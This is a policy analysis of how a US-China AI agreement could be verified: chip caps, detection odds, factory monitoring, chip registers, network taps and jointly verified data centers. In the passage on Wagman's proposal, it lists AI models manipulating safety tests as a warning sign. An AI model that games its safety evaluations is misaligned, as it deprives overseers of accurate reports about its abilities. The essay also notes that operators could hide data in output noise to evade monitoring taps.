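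Their forecast is about AI systems. A cap on total chips avoids part of the problem, because every chip counts and an inspector doesn't need to know which ones are doing military work. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments between the world wars could similarly have limited all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check than a limit on military ones but would have hurt the civilian economy. A chip cap has the same drawback, since it would restrict hospitals and online shops as well as armies.

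The pessimistic forecast is more plausible for a cap on training, because inspectors would have to distinguish training from the everyday running of existing models. Integration is a problem under either cap, because inspectors at an Alibaba data center would see some of Alibaba's business whatever they came to check.

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence doesn't cover chips directly, because they leave out components such as microprocessors, as well as factory equipment. They think most of the technologies they excluded would belong in the dead zone. Advanced AI chips differ from most of the excluded technologies because so few factories make them. In that respect they are more like enriched uranium, which inspectors have monitored for decades even though its civilian and military uses are also hard to tell apart.

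### Can better monitoring make a deal harder?

In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better technology could make agreement harder, even if it seems to solve the problem of inspectors either seeing too little or learning too much. He considers an agreement under which each country must declare training runs above a threshold and let the other monitor them.

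The tools that detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from the records of permitted ones. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's chips are. Analysts could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when the next model is due. They could also store the data and study it years later with better AI. A government that expects this will share less data, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. Opponents of the deal on that side then cite the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, and the first government becomes more worried about spying.

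In the earlier example, monitoring needed at least a 39% chance of detecting a violation, and the inspected state would tolerate a chance of up to 50%. If better analysis made the same records more revealing, that state might tolerate only 35%, and no deal would be possible. But better technology also lets the other side see more without inspections. If satellites and other intelligence had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, the two sides could make a deal with no inspections. Better monitoring can therefore narrow the room for agreement, as Daley says, or widen it, depending on whether it improves outside detection more than it increases the risk of sharing records.

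Scholars disagree about the Cold War evidence. Coe and Vaynman attribute the first major US-Soviet missile limits, in 1972, mainly to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the missiles themselves. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was putting them in underground silos that looked nothing like civilian launch pads. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, the physical form of AI computing will matter more than the quality of the sensors. An agreement will then be easier to check while companies use a few huge data centers than if they spread the work across many small ones.

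Daley's argument also suggests that openness could disadvantage China as well as the United States. If both countries handed over identical records, the country with better AI would probably learn more from them. American models still lead on many measures, so Beijing could reasonably fear that equal disclosure would benefit Washington more.

### What American skeptics fear

American skeptics of a deal can accept that inspections might work and still object that cheating would be easier for China, whose companies have less to fear from leaks. If US intelligence found hidden chips anyway, it might have to keep the finding secret to protect its source.

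Washington would also have to act on the violations it detected. The National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If Washington punished only half of the violations it detected in the earlier example, monitoring would need an 89% chance of exposing a secret effort to deter cheating, instead of 39%. Washington publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but took five years to withdraw. A similar delay over AI could let the violator train several generations of models. That would hurt the United States more under a cap, which would hold American companies back, than under a duty to give notice, so skeptics have a stronger case against a cap.

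NIPP also thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as something to count and cap. In its view, AI is a general capability that rests on a country's industrial base, and China gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. Its point about general capability applies more to limits on what AI models can do than to limits on chips. NIPP itself lists computing power among the inputs that countries compete over, and chips can be counted, if imperfectly.

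Other doubters worry less about cheating than about whether Beijing would sign at all. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China is far less likely to accept safety agreements that would constrain its AI development than it was to agree in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. It notes that Washington and Moscow made no substantive progress on nuclear limits until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that China's leaders have no comparable experience. James Andrew Lewis, a former US negotiator with China, was asked in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said "the short answer is no", citing different perceptions of the risk and a lack of data, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). More openness would help with the missing data, but it wouldn't make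 Beijing more worried about AI.

### Why Beijing distrusts transparency

In nuclear policy, Chinese officials have long argued that openness about numbers favors the stronger side. A country with few warheads deters an attack partly because the attacker can't be sure of destroying them all, and a full list would make them easier to destroy. China prefers to be open about its intentions, and points to its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In 2020, when the United States wanted China to join its arms talks with Russia, the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control chief, Fu Cong, said China would be happy to take part if the United States, which had more than ten times as many warheads, first cut its arsenal to China's level. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up.

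The gap in AI chips is about as wide. Washington could use a detailed Chinese declaration to choose which suppliers to sanction and, in a war, which buildings to attack. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of US chip controls, warns that either country might consider cyber or physical attacks on the other's data centers if it thought its rival was about to build human-level general AI.

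Hidden nuclear warheads can discourage a first strike because they might survive it and be used in return. Hidden chips pose no such threat, so the comparison with nuclear weapons fails on this point. The largest data centers are also hard to hide. Daley notes that a country that is behind may also welcome warning of its rival's training runs, while the leader may see little reason to give it.

China can already learn a lot about American data centers from permits, company statements and newspapers, so it would learn less from a deal than the United States would. Washington may have to offer something besides equal access, such as limits on new chip controls.

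Beijing's reaction to the slowdown proposals of September 2026 was mostly about American motives and had little to do with inspections. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. He described China as an authoritarian country that might abuse the technology, but also urged Washington to seek international limits with Beijing. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives" and provoking confrontation, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian news site The Insider. A column in Global Times called the proposal part of a Cold War playbook meant to preserve American dominance. China's minister of state security, writing in a journal run by the country's internet regulator, complained that some countries used national security as a pretext to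 keep others from advanced technology.

These statements suggest that Beijing mainly objected to being held back. They may overstate its opposition to any agreement, because Xi agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel less than two weeks later. Trump also rejected the slowdown on the same day as the Chinese foreign ministry, so Beijing was responding to an idea the US government didn't support either.

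The Cairo Review essay blames US chip controls for blocking a shared system of AI safety rules. The controls add to Chinese suspicion, but they haven't prevented all cooperation. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, about a year after Washington introduced its first broad controls. But the declaration was not binding, and nobody has tested whether China would accept inspections while the controls remain.

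### China and permanent second place

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. It says Washington should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress and offer to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown.

China might refuse because its companies own far fewer chips. The five largest US hyperscalers are estimated to own about 14 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese companies about 1 million. If both sides froze their fleets or cut them by 20%, the American companies would keep their 14-to-1 lead. If each country accepted a cap of 5 million, the American companies would have to give up 9 million while China could add 4 million. All three rules impose identical duties, but the cap would remove most of the American lead. Beijing and Washington could therefore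 disagree about which rule was reciprocal, even if each could count the other's chips perfectly.

A country can have fewer chips without having much weaker AI. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models scored about 3% below their American rivals on benchmarks, compared with 15% earlier in the year. Benchmarks can miss important differences, but if the gap is small, China may see less need to match the American chip fleet before it negotiates, and also less need for a deal.

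The threat to throttle China is meant to bring it into an agreement, but it could backfire. It would seem to confirm Beijing's claim in September that American talk of safety is meant to hold China back. Tighter controls would also encourage smuggling and speed up the switch to Chinese-made chips, and both would leave Washington with poorer records of the chips China has. Salib could reply that Beijing has little reason to slow down if it expects to catch up anyway, and this seems right. But poorer records could make any agreement harder to check.

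### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries can manage without trust (*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, 2026). She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs that dangerous abilities are close. These might include a rapid increase in AI research done by AI, more skillful attempts by models to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs appeared faster than safety measures could keep up, both countries would slow or stop certain kinds of development. She argues that neither government would gain from losing control of such systems, even if they agreed on little else.

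Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that compliance is rational. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, also argues that a deal needs shared self-interest more than trust. The formula partly supports both arguments. If the cheater stands to lose 40 instead of 20 when the deal collapses, the required chance of detection falls from 39% to 14%. A valuable deal can therefore survive with fairly weak monitoring, provided the other side would end it after a violation.

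But most of Wagman's warning signs would be harder for a foreign government to see than chips. A satellite can show that a data center is running, but not how much of a company's research its AI is doing or whether a model tried to deceive its testers. Each government would have to rely on the other country's companies to report these things. Her pact needs less trust in the other side's intentions than a cap on training does, but at least as much transparency.

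The companies would also face a conflict of interest. If a company had to stop work after reporting a warning sign, its managers would have reason to interpret the evidence as harmless.

### Identical duties and equal assurance

Negotiators of a reciprocal deal could seek identical obligations, such as ten inspections a year for each country, or equal assurance, meaning each government is equally likely to discover a serious violation by the other. If one country is easier to observe from outside, identical obligations won't produce equal assurance.

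Suppose China has a 60% chance of finding a hidden American cluster without inspections, and the United States has a 30% chance of finding a hidden Chinese one. Both then accept the same inspections, which have a 50% chance of finding a hidden cluster that other methods miss.

China's assurance = 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%

US assurance = 1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 65%

The United States could reach 80% only if inspections in China had a 71% chance of finding the cluster. China would have to accept more visits or wider access than the United States did. That would be hard to justify in Beijing, where officials and schoolbooks call the agreements that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century "unequal treaties".

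Equal assurance may not be necessary, though. Deterrence depends on each side having a high enough chance of detecting the other's cheating. If a 60% chance is enough to make cheating unattractive, identical inspections work for both countries, even though China remains better informed. If the requirement is 70%, they give China enough assurance but not the United States. Unequal transparency blocks the deal only in the second case, and only if China refuses the extra access the United States would need.

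The required level is partly a political choice, as it was for the 1963 inspection quotas. Daley notes that opponents of a nuclear test ban often pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody was sure how practical it was, so each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Critics of an AI agreement could similarly describe every imaginable hidden cluster as proof that China would cheat, while supporters could dismiss a real weakness as a political excuse.

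Negotiators could write a rule that is the same for both countries but leads to more inspections in China. For example, it might allow either side to visit any large data center that lacks detailed public records. Most of those sites would probably be Chinese. China would notice the imbalance, but it could avoid some of the visits by publishing more records.

The timing of a deal may depend on events that have little to do with chips. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Governments that expected the other side to deceive them may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

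### When the uncertainty matters

A large error in the estimate of China's chips can matter less than a small one, depending on what an agreement limits. Start with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing power. Suppose they really own twice as much, and the extra chips are also missing from the world total. China's share becomes:

(2 × 5) ÷ (100 + 5) ≈ 9.5%

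If China had twice as much computing power as estimated, the share of the five largest US hyperscalers would fall from about 70% to 67%, and they would still have seven times as much as China. If the agreement were meant only to preserve a rough balance of total capacity, that error would probably not change Washington's judgment of who was ahead. It would matter more for forecasts. If China's fleet were doubling every year, China would be a year further along than Washington believed.

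A limit on single training runs is much more sensitive. Suppose China hid 100,000 H100-equivalents and used them for 90 days, with the same assumptions about speed as in the earlier training-run example:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

That is three times the 10^26 threshold, using only 0.5% of the world's computing power. The table shows both effects for hidden clusters of different sizes, assuming China has 1 million declared H100-equivalents and the rest of the world has 19 million.

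| Hidden H100-equivalents | China's true share of the world total | Largest 90-day training run | Above 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | None in secret | No |
| 10,000 | 5.05% | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| 100,000 | 5.5% | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 3 × 10^27 | Yes |

These run times assume that the hidden chips can work together efficiently, which is harder if they are at many sites. A higher threshold would give the other side longer to find a hidden cluster, since 100,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^27 operations. But it would also permit larger runs, which the two governments might not consider safe.

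The cluster would have to be found before training ends, because a company can copy a trained model. Daley points out that a late discovery provides information but no warning. In an earlier example, five independent intelligence methods together had an 83% chance of exposing a secret project within a year. If the daily chance of exposure is constant, they would have only about a 36% chance of exposing it during a 90-day run. They would have more time if the cluster required a new building, since it could be detected during construction, but less if a company filled an existing data center with undeclared chips.

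China would face much the same difficulty. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs alone spans a range of 1.4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 14 hidden clusters of 100,000 each. Permits and journalists would make it harder to hide a building in the US, but they might not reveal an undeclared training run in a known one. Neither government could rely on outside estimates of the other's total computing power to check compliance with a limit on single runs.

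## Which verification arrangements could work between unequally open parties?

Outside estimates are too rough to police a limit on chips or training, so an agreement would need checks that both governments consent to. Inspectors can count chips as they leave the factory, count them again in data centers, or examine what the chips compute. American openness helps China less with each successive check, because permits and company accounts show buildings, megawatts and dollars, but not how many chips a building holds or which models are trained there. To learn those things, China needs inspections in the United States nearly as much as the United States needs them in China.

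### Counting chips at the factory

Monitors at the factory can count chips before anyone can hide them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which monitors would start at the plants that make dies and high-bandwidth memory, then follow each chip through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Any plant without monitors would have to stop making AI chips.

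The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it under present conditions. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the earlier examples. Washington and Beijing are far from agreeing to such a ban, but the draft's counting rules could also work in a milder agreement.

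Packaging plants look like the best place to count AI chips, because dies and memory become a finished chip there. Scher and colleagues note that large amounts of fast memory make AI chips easy to tell from phone chips. Monitors at the exit would not need to see how SMIC prints its circuits. Similarly, inspectors under the INF Treaty could weigh large vehicles leaving a missile plant, and x-ray some of them, without entering the plant.

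A missile needs a large truck, but a suitcase could hold dozens of AI chips, so monitors would have to compare what enters the plant with what leaves. A Huawei 910C takes two dies and eight memory stacks, so a plant that receives 1 million dies and 4 million stacks should produce 500,000 chips. If it ships 440,000 and shows the monitors 40,000 rejects, 20,000 are missing.

Factory monitoring would mainly make China more transparent, because SMIC's output and China's memory supply are among the most disputed numbers on either side. It would also show Washington what share of SMIC's dies work and how much the export controls hurt. Monitoring both sides equally would be awkward, because most American companies' AI chips come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, whose government Beijing doesn't recognise, and TSMC would have to admit monitors who report to China. Monitors from a third country might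 satisfy everyone. The equipment is ordinary (cameras, scales, seals), but the draft leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex.

Factory monitors also can't count the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already in use. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not on their share of the total, so this stock would matter even if new production soon dwarfed it.

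### A register and random samples

Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them. Governments would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so a government couldn't account for missing chips by falsely claiming they had broken.

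Inspectors would not have to see every chip. They could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 1% of the entries are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Inspectors need to sample about as many chips from a fleet of 10 million as from one of 100,000, so a large American fleet would require little more inspection than a smaller Chinese one.

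This sample tests whether the register's entries are correct, but a country trying to stay under a cap would leave chips off the register. To test whether it is complete, inspectors can take serial numbers from Nvidia's or Huawei's sales records and look for them in the register. Scher and colleagues expect sales records to give some protection even against secret government projects, because these projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels. That protection seems more likely for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's, because Beijing could order Huawei to falsify its records.

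Searches would have to find the rest. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100 chips. They may be too optimistic about the 10,000-chip clusters. An Ascend cluster with that much computing power would draw about 21 megawatts, and Epoch AI has trouble finding clusters that draw less than 100 megawatts. Finding it would therefore depend more on spies and records than on satellites.

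A register exposes much more than a national total, including China's smuggled chips, American companies' fleet sizes and both countries' sites. It is also the arrangement closest to ready. MIRI's *Summary* of its own survey, by Scher and Thiergart, says that inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. The host could protect unrelated secrets through managed access, as chemical plants do.

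### Devices that record a data center's traffic

Counting the chips doesn't reveal whether they are training a forbidden model. To check that, several researchers favour network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The tap computes a hash of the data, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Nobody can recover the data from the hash. The host keeps the data and the foreign government receives only the hashes, so the government can detect if the host later substitutes a different record.

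*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. An operator could still train an undeclared model inside the cluster, but could not secretly send it out through those wires. Harack and colleagues, the Oxford group, warn that a skilled operator might hide information in details that look like noise, such as the last digits of numbers in a permitted output.

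The host also needs to know that the tap isn't being used to spy on it. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests making taps simple enough for people to inspect physically. The host could then attach its own splitter to the tap's outgoing cable and see every bit that goes to the other government.

Scher and Thiergart consider a cruder method promising, which is to limit how much data a group of chips can exchange with the rest of the data center. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. When chips run an existing language model, they send out little more than text. When many groups train one model together, they have to exchange long lists of corrections to it. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, two bytes per correction and a limit of 1 gigabit per second. One exchange would last about 27 minutes:

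100 billion × 2 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds

A training run with 50,000 exchanges would need two and a half years for the transfers alone, while sending half a million tokens (word fragments) of output per second, at four bytes each, would use less than 2% of the link. But a better training method that needed one-hundredth as many exchanges would cut the transfer time to nine days. Researchers keep improving such methods, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

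Power meters could support either method if they are not too precise. According to Harack and colleagues, someone who reads a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it, while averages don't pose the same danger. Daley fears that even readings that are harmless individually could be revealing when combined.

American openness helps little here, so taps reduce the two countries' opacity about equally. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might build and install monitoring devices of this general kind within several months of focused work. They were less sure about taps across whole data centers, whose cost and difficulty remained open questions.

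### The trouble with monitors inside the chip

Chips could also provide evidence of their own location. A chip that holds a secret digital key can prove its identity to a distant server, and the time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Shanghai within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Features like this could replace many inspections, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a thief who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

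The political difficulty is that both governments already fear chips that can report to a foreign power or shut down on its command. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches, and the regulator published no evidence of either. Still, the concern about future chips was reasonable, because members of Congress had introduced a bill to require location checks. MIRI's draft treaty goes further and lists remote deactivation among its possible methods.

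The United States distrusts Huawei's hardware at least as much. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee urged American companies not to buy Huawei's network equipment. In 2022 US regulators stopped approving new Huawei equipment for sale, and Congress has provided about $5 billion to help small carriers remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. Huawei denies spying for Beijing. If AI chips reported their own location and workload, Washington would suspect that Huawei had designed its Ascend chips to send false reports, and Beijing would suspect that Nvidia chips in China were sending too much information.

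Showing the other side the design might not be enough. From 2010 Huawei ran a center in Banbury, England, where British experts examined its products and source code for the UK government. In 2018 the center's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment, partly because the experts couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. The problem is worse with advanced chips. Harack and colleagues say nobody can check the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. Newly designed chips would also take years to replace those already installed.

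Separate devices avoid much of this. They can use older, simpler processors that both countries can examine or even make together, and they work with chips of any brand. Harack and colleagues suggest that if the two countries can't agree on one device, they could install two independently designed devices on the same cable and compare the hashes. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that decades of talks between Washington and Moscow never produced a chip design that both sides trusted, but that each felt safe relying on its own chips. Using two devices, one from each country, would similarly let each side rely on its own.

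A separate device can monitor only what passes through a cable or a power line, whereas a monitor inside the chip could observe the computation itself. Inspectors would also have to return to check that nobody had added a second cable. For an agreement between these two governments, these drawbacks seem preferable to relying on a chip that one side refuses to trust.

### One training run in a jointly verified data center

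Hashes show that a record is unchanged, but someone still has to read the record to learn whether the computation was allowed. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral country, in a separate data center that both governments would help build, inspect and guard. Neither government could bring anything in or take anything out without the other's agreement.

Suppose Alibaba has a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents and declares that it used 2,000 of them for ten days to adapt an existing model for online shopping. At the usual 40% of peak speed, that is about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of a 10^26 limit. The check would go roughly like this:

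1. Before the run, inspectors from both countries examine the building's chips and wiring, install the taps and seal the equipment.
2. During the run, the taps send hashes of the code, the training data and regular snapshots of the model to both governments. Alibaba stores the originals.
3. After the run, the United States picks 30 of the 960 quarter-hours at random. Alibaba had to commit to its records before it knew which ones.
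4. Alibaba sends the encrypted records for those quarter-hours to the neutral center, where computers calculate the hashes again. If a hash doesn't match, Alibaba has changed the record.
5. The center repeats the 30 pieces of training from one snapshot to the next and compares the results with Alibaba's. It can also run American tests on the model without showing Alibaba the questions.
6. Both governments learn whether the run passed, and the center erases Alibaba's data.

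If Alibaba had used a tenth of the quarter-hours for something else, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of those quarter-hours. If it had used only 1%, the chance would be 26%, but the amount of hidden work would also be much smaller.

The operator must also account for the other 8,000 chips. Over ten days, the whole data center has 2.4 million chip-hours available. The declared run accounts for 480,000, and if similar checks confirm that another 1.82 million went to serving customers, 100,000 remain unexplained. That is enough for about 1.4 × 10^23 operations. An operator who used the same amount of unexplained time in every ten-day period would need 19 years to reach 10^26 operations.

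In principle, this arrangement exposes almost nothing except the result, so it is the most attractive one for a closed country and for companies with valuable secrets. But repeated runs may not match exactly because rounding differences build up, so the check needs a tolerance, which a cheat could exploit. A model that uses the internet while running is hard to check because it can send and receive data. A center that holds both countries' AI secrets would also be an extraordinary target for hackers. Harack and colleagues know of no civilian AI data center that could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. They suggest that each government might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines.

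The center also needs computers that both sides trust. Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code without seeing each other's data, but Nvidia didn't design the H100 generation's version to resist sophisticated physical attacks. China might refuse to rely on it anyway. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a design meant to work without chips that both sides trust. It would keep the evaluation computers disconnected from outside networks and catch tampering by repeating calculations and comparing the results.

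If the automatic tests were inconclusive, Harack and colleagues imagine human assessors who would look at the data and report a single bit, compliant or not. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, the strictest version would isolate them for years afterwards, which the researchers consider unworkable in most cases.

Even a perfect verification center would check only the computations that a country declares. A hidden data center would have no taps and send no hashes, so finding one would still depend on the chip register and the search for missing chips.

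### How soon it could work

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet verify rules on data center computations, but that governments could after about five years of serious effort. They judged that agreements to pool AI resources could already be verified. When asked whether agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies could be verified, they answered "maybe" even after five years. Their forecast depends on political will, and seventeen months later neither government has announced a verification program as part of the talks, so the five years of effort have hardly begun.

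MIRI's November 2024 survey sounds more hopeful. Scher and Thiergart thought many agreements could probably be verified even at short notice, although most of the methods they listed needed years of research. The difference comes largely from what each group is willing to demand. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and would use inspectors to make up for missing technology. MIRI's later draft treaty even requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. The Oxford group wants methods that would work on military and intelligence computing without revealing secrets. Inspectors could probably start work soon if both governments tolerated the intrusion, but a deal that protects both countries' secrets needs technology that isn't ready.

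Researchers made progress in 2026, mostly with separate devices. The working paper and the proposal by Cankaya and colleagues both appeared in June, and the working paper's design is meant for existing data centers. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports growing interest in small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts. Two companies have gone further, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo. Amodo is building a pilot that puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s and would re-run computations to check them. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods against simulated cheating on racks of H100s.

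These projects work at the scale of racks, while the clusters that matter most to an agreement hold tens of thousands of chips. The projects also don't show whether Chinese engineers would accept the equipment. A joint test by American and Chinese teams would be more informative than a larger American one, because the main doubt is whether each side would trust the other's device.

| Arrangement | Whose opacity it mainly reduces | What it exposes | Readiness in December 2026 |
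|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors at factories and packaging plants | China's | Output, defect rates, effects of export controls | Equipment exists; nobody has agreed on procedures |
| Register with random inspections | Both, but China's more | Chip locations and company fleets | Could start almost immediately |
| Network taps and other separate devices | Both about equally | Hashes and patterns of use | Small pilots |
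| Monitors inside chips | Both, if either side believed them | Location and possibly workloads | Years away for new designs; serious distrust |
| Jointly verified data center | Both about equally | In principle, only whether a run complied | Designs and pilots of some parts |

### Sensitive sites

MIRI's draft treaty allows verification procedures to differ with a facility's sensitivity. A military data center might have more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors than a commercial one. Scher and colleagues say this would make the treaty easier to accept, but could harm the treaty if one side saw the differences as unfair.

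The two governments would probably argue over how many chips could get lighter inspection. If each could exempt 2% of its fleet entirely, China would exempt about 20,000 H100-equivalents and the United States about 280,000, counting only the five largest hyperscalers. The American chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about ten days, while the Chinese chips would need nearly five months. A percentage exemption would therefore give the United States more room to cheat, even though it is the more open country. If each could instead exempt 20,000 chips, the United States might not have room for all its classified computing.

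Harack and colleagues propose a way to monitor military chips without revealing where they are. Inspectors from both countries would check a small data center built into a shipping container and seal it, and the owner would then move it to a secret location. The container would keep sending proof that nobody had opened it, and if the signals stopped, the owner would have to bring it in for inspection. The other side might still find it, for example by setting off a small earthquake and noting when the container's sensors registered the shock. The idea needs more work, but it gives militaries an alternative to a blanket exemption.

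### A sequence of steps

Governments could adopt these measures in stages. Scher and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Yearly confidential reports on the most important AI systems and notice of large training runs would follow. The two countries would then test ways to verify how chips are used before any limits took effect. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

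The yearly reports would include data center locations early on. It would be more cautious to start with national totals and withhold locations until the inspections, because totals don't show the other side where to attack.

| Step | What the United States gains | What China gains |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of AI incidents | Warning of accidents that Chinese media might not report | Warning from the country with most of the strongest models |
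| National totals by type of chip | An official figure to compare with intelligence | A count of fleets that American companies don't publish, including a total for classified chips |
| Factory records | Figures for SMIC's dies and China's memory supply | Figures for Google's and Amazon's own chips, if their manufacturers agree |
| Inspections of random samples | Access to sites with few public records | Chip counts for buildings that permits describe only in megawatts |

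Network taps and a jointly verified data center could follow when they are ready. A cap on training would have to wait until then, unless the parties accepted very intrusive inspections.

An American skeptic could object that the early steps favor the more closed party. Beijing could send false totals that Washington couldn't check, while a leak might expose a false American total. China would get credit for cooperating and could then put off inspections for years. Scher and colleagues concede that any gradual approach gives states more opportunities to hide chips. This matters most for the opening stock of chips, which can't be checked through later accounting.

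The best reply is that a false total does little damage while no limit depends on it. It also becomes a liability later, because if China declares 1 million chips and its factory and import records then imply 1.3 million, it has to explain the difference or forge years of records to match. The objection also overlooks the case where both countries tell the truth. China then reveals more than the US at this stage, because outsiders know less about its chips to begin with.

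The reply works only if Washington makes only reversible concessions until it receives the factory records. It could withdraw a promise to hold off on new export controls if the records never came, but it couldn't take back a million advanced chips already sold to China. The governments could also agree that if factory records don't follow within a year of the first totals, both sides stop exchanging totals and any promises made in return lapse.
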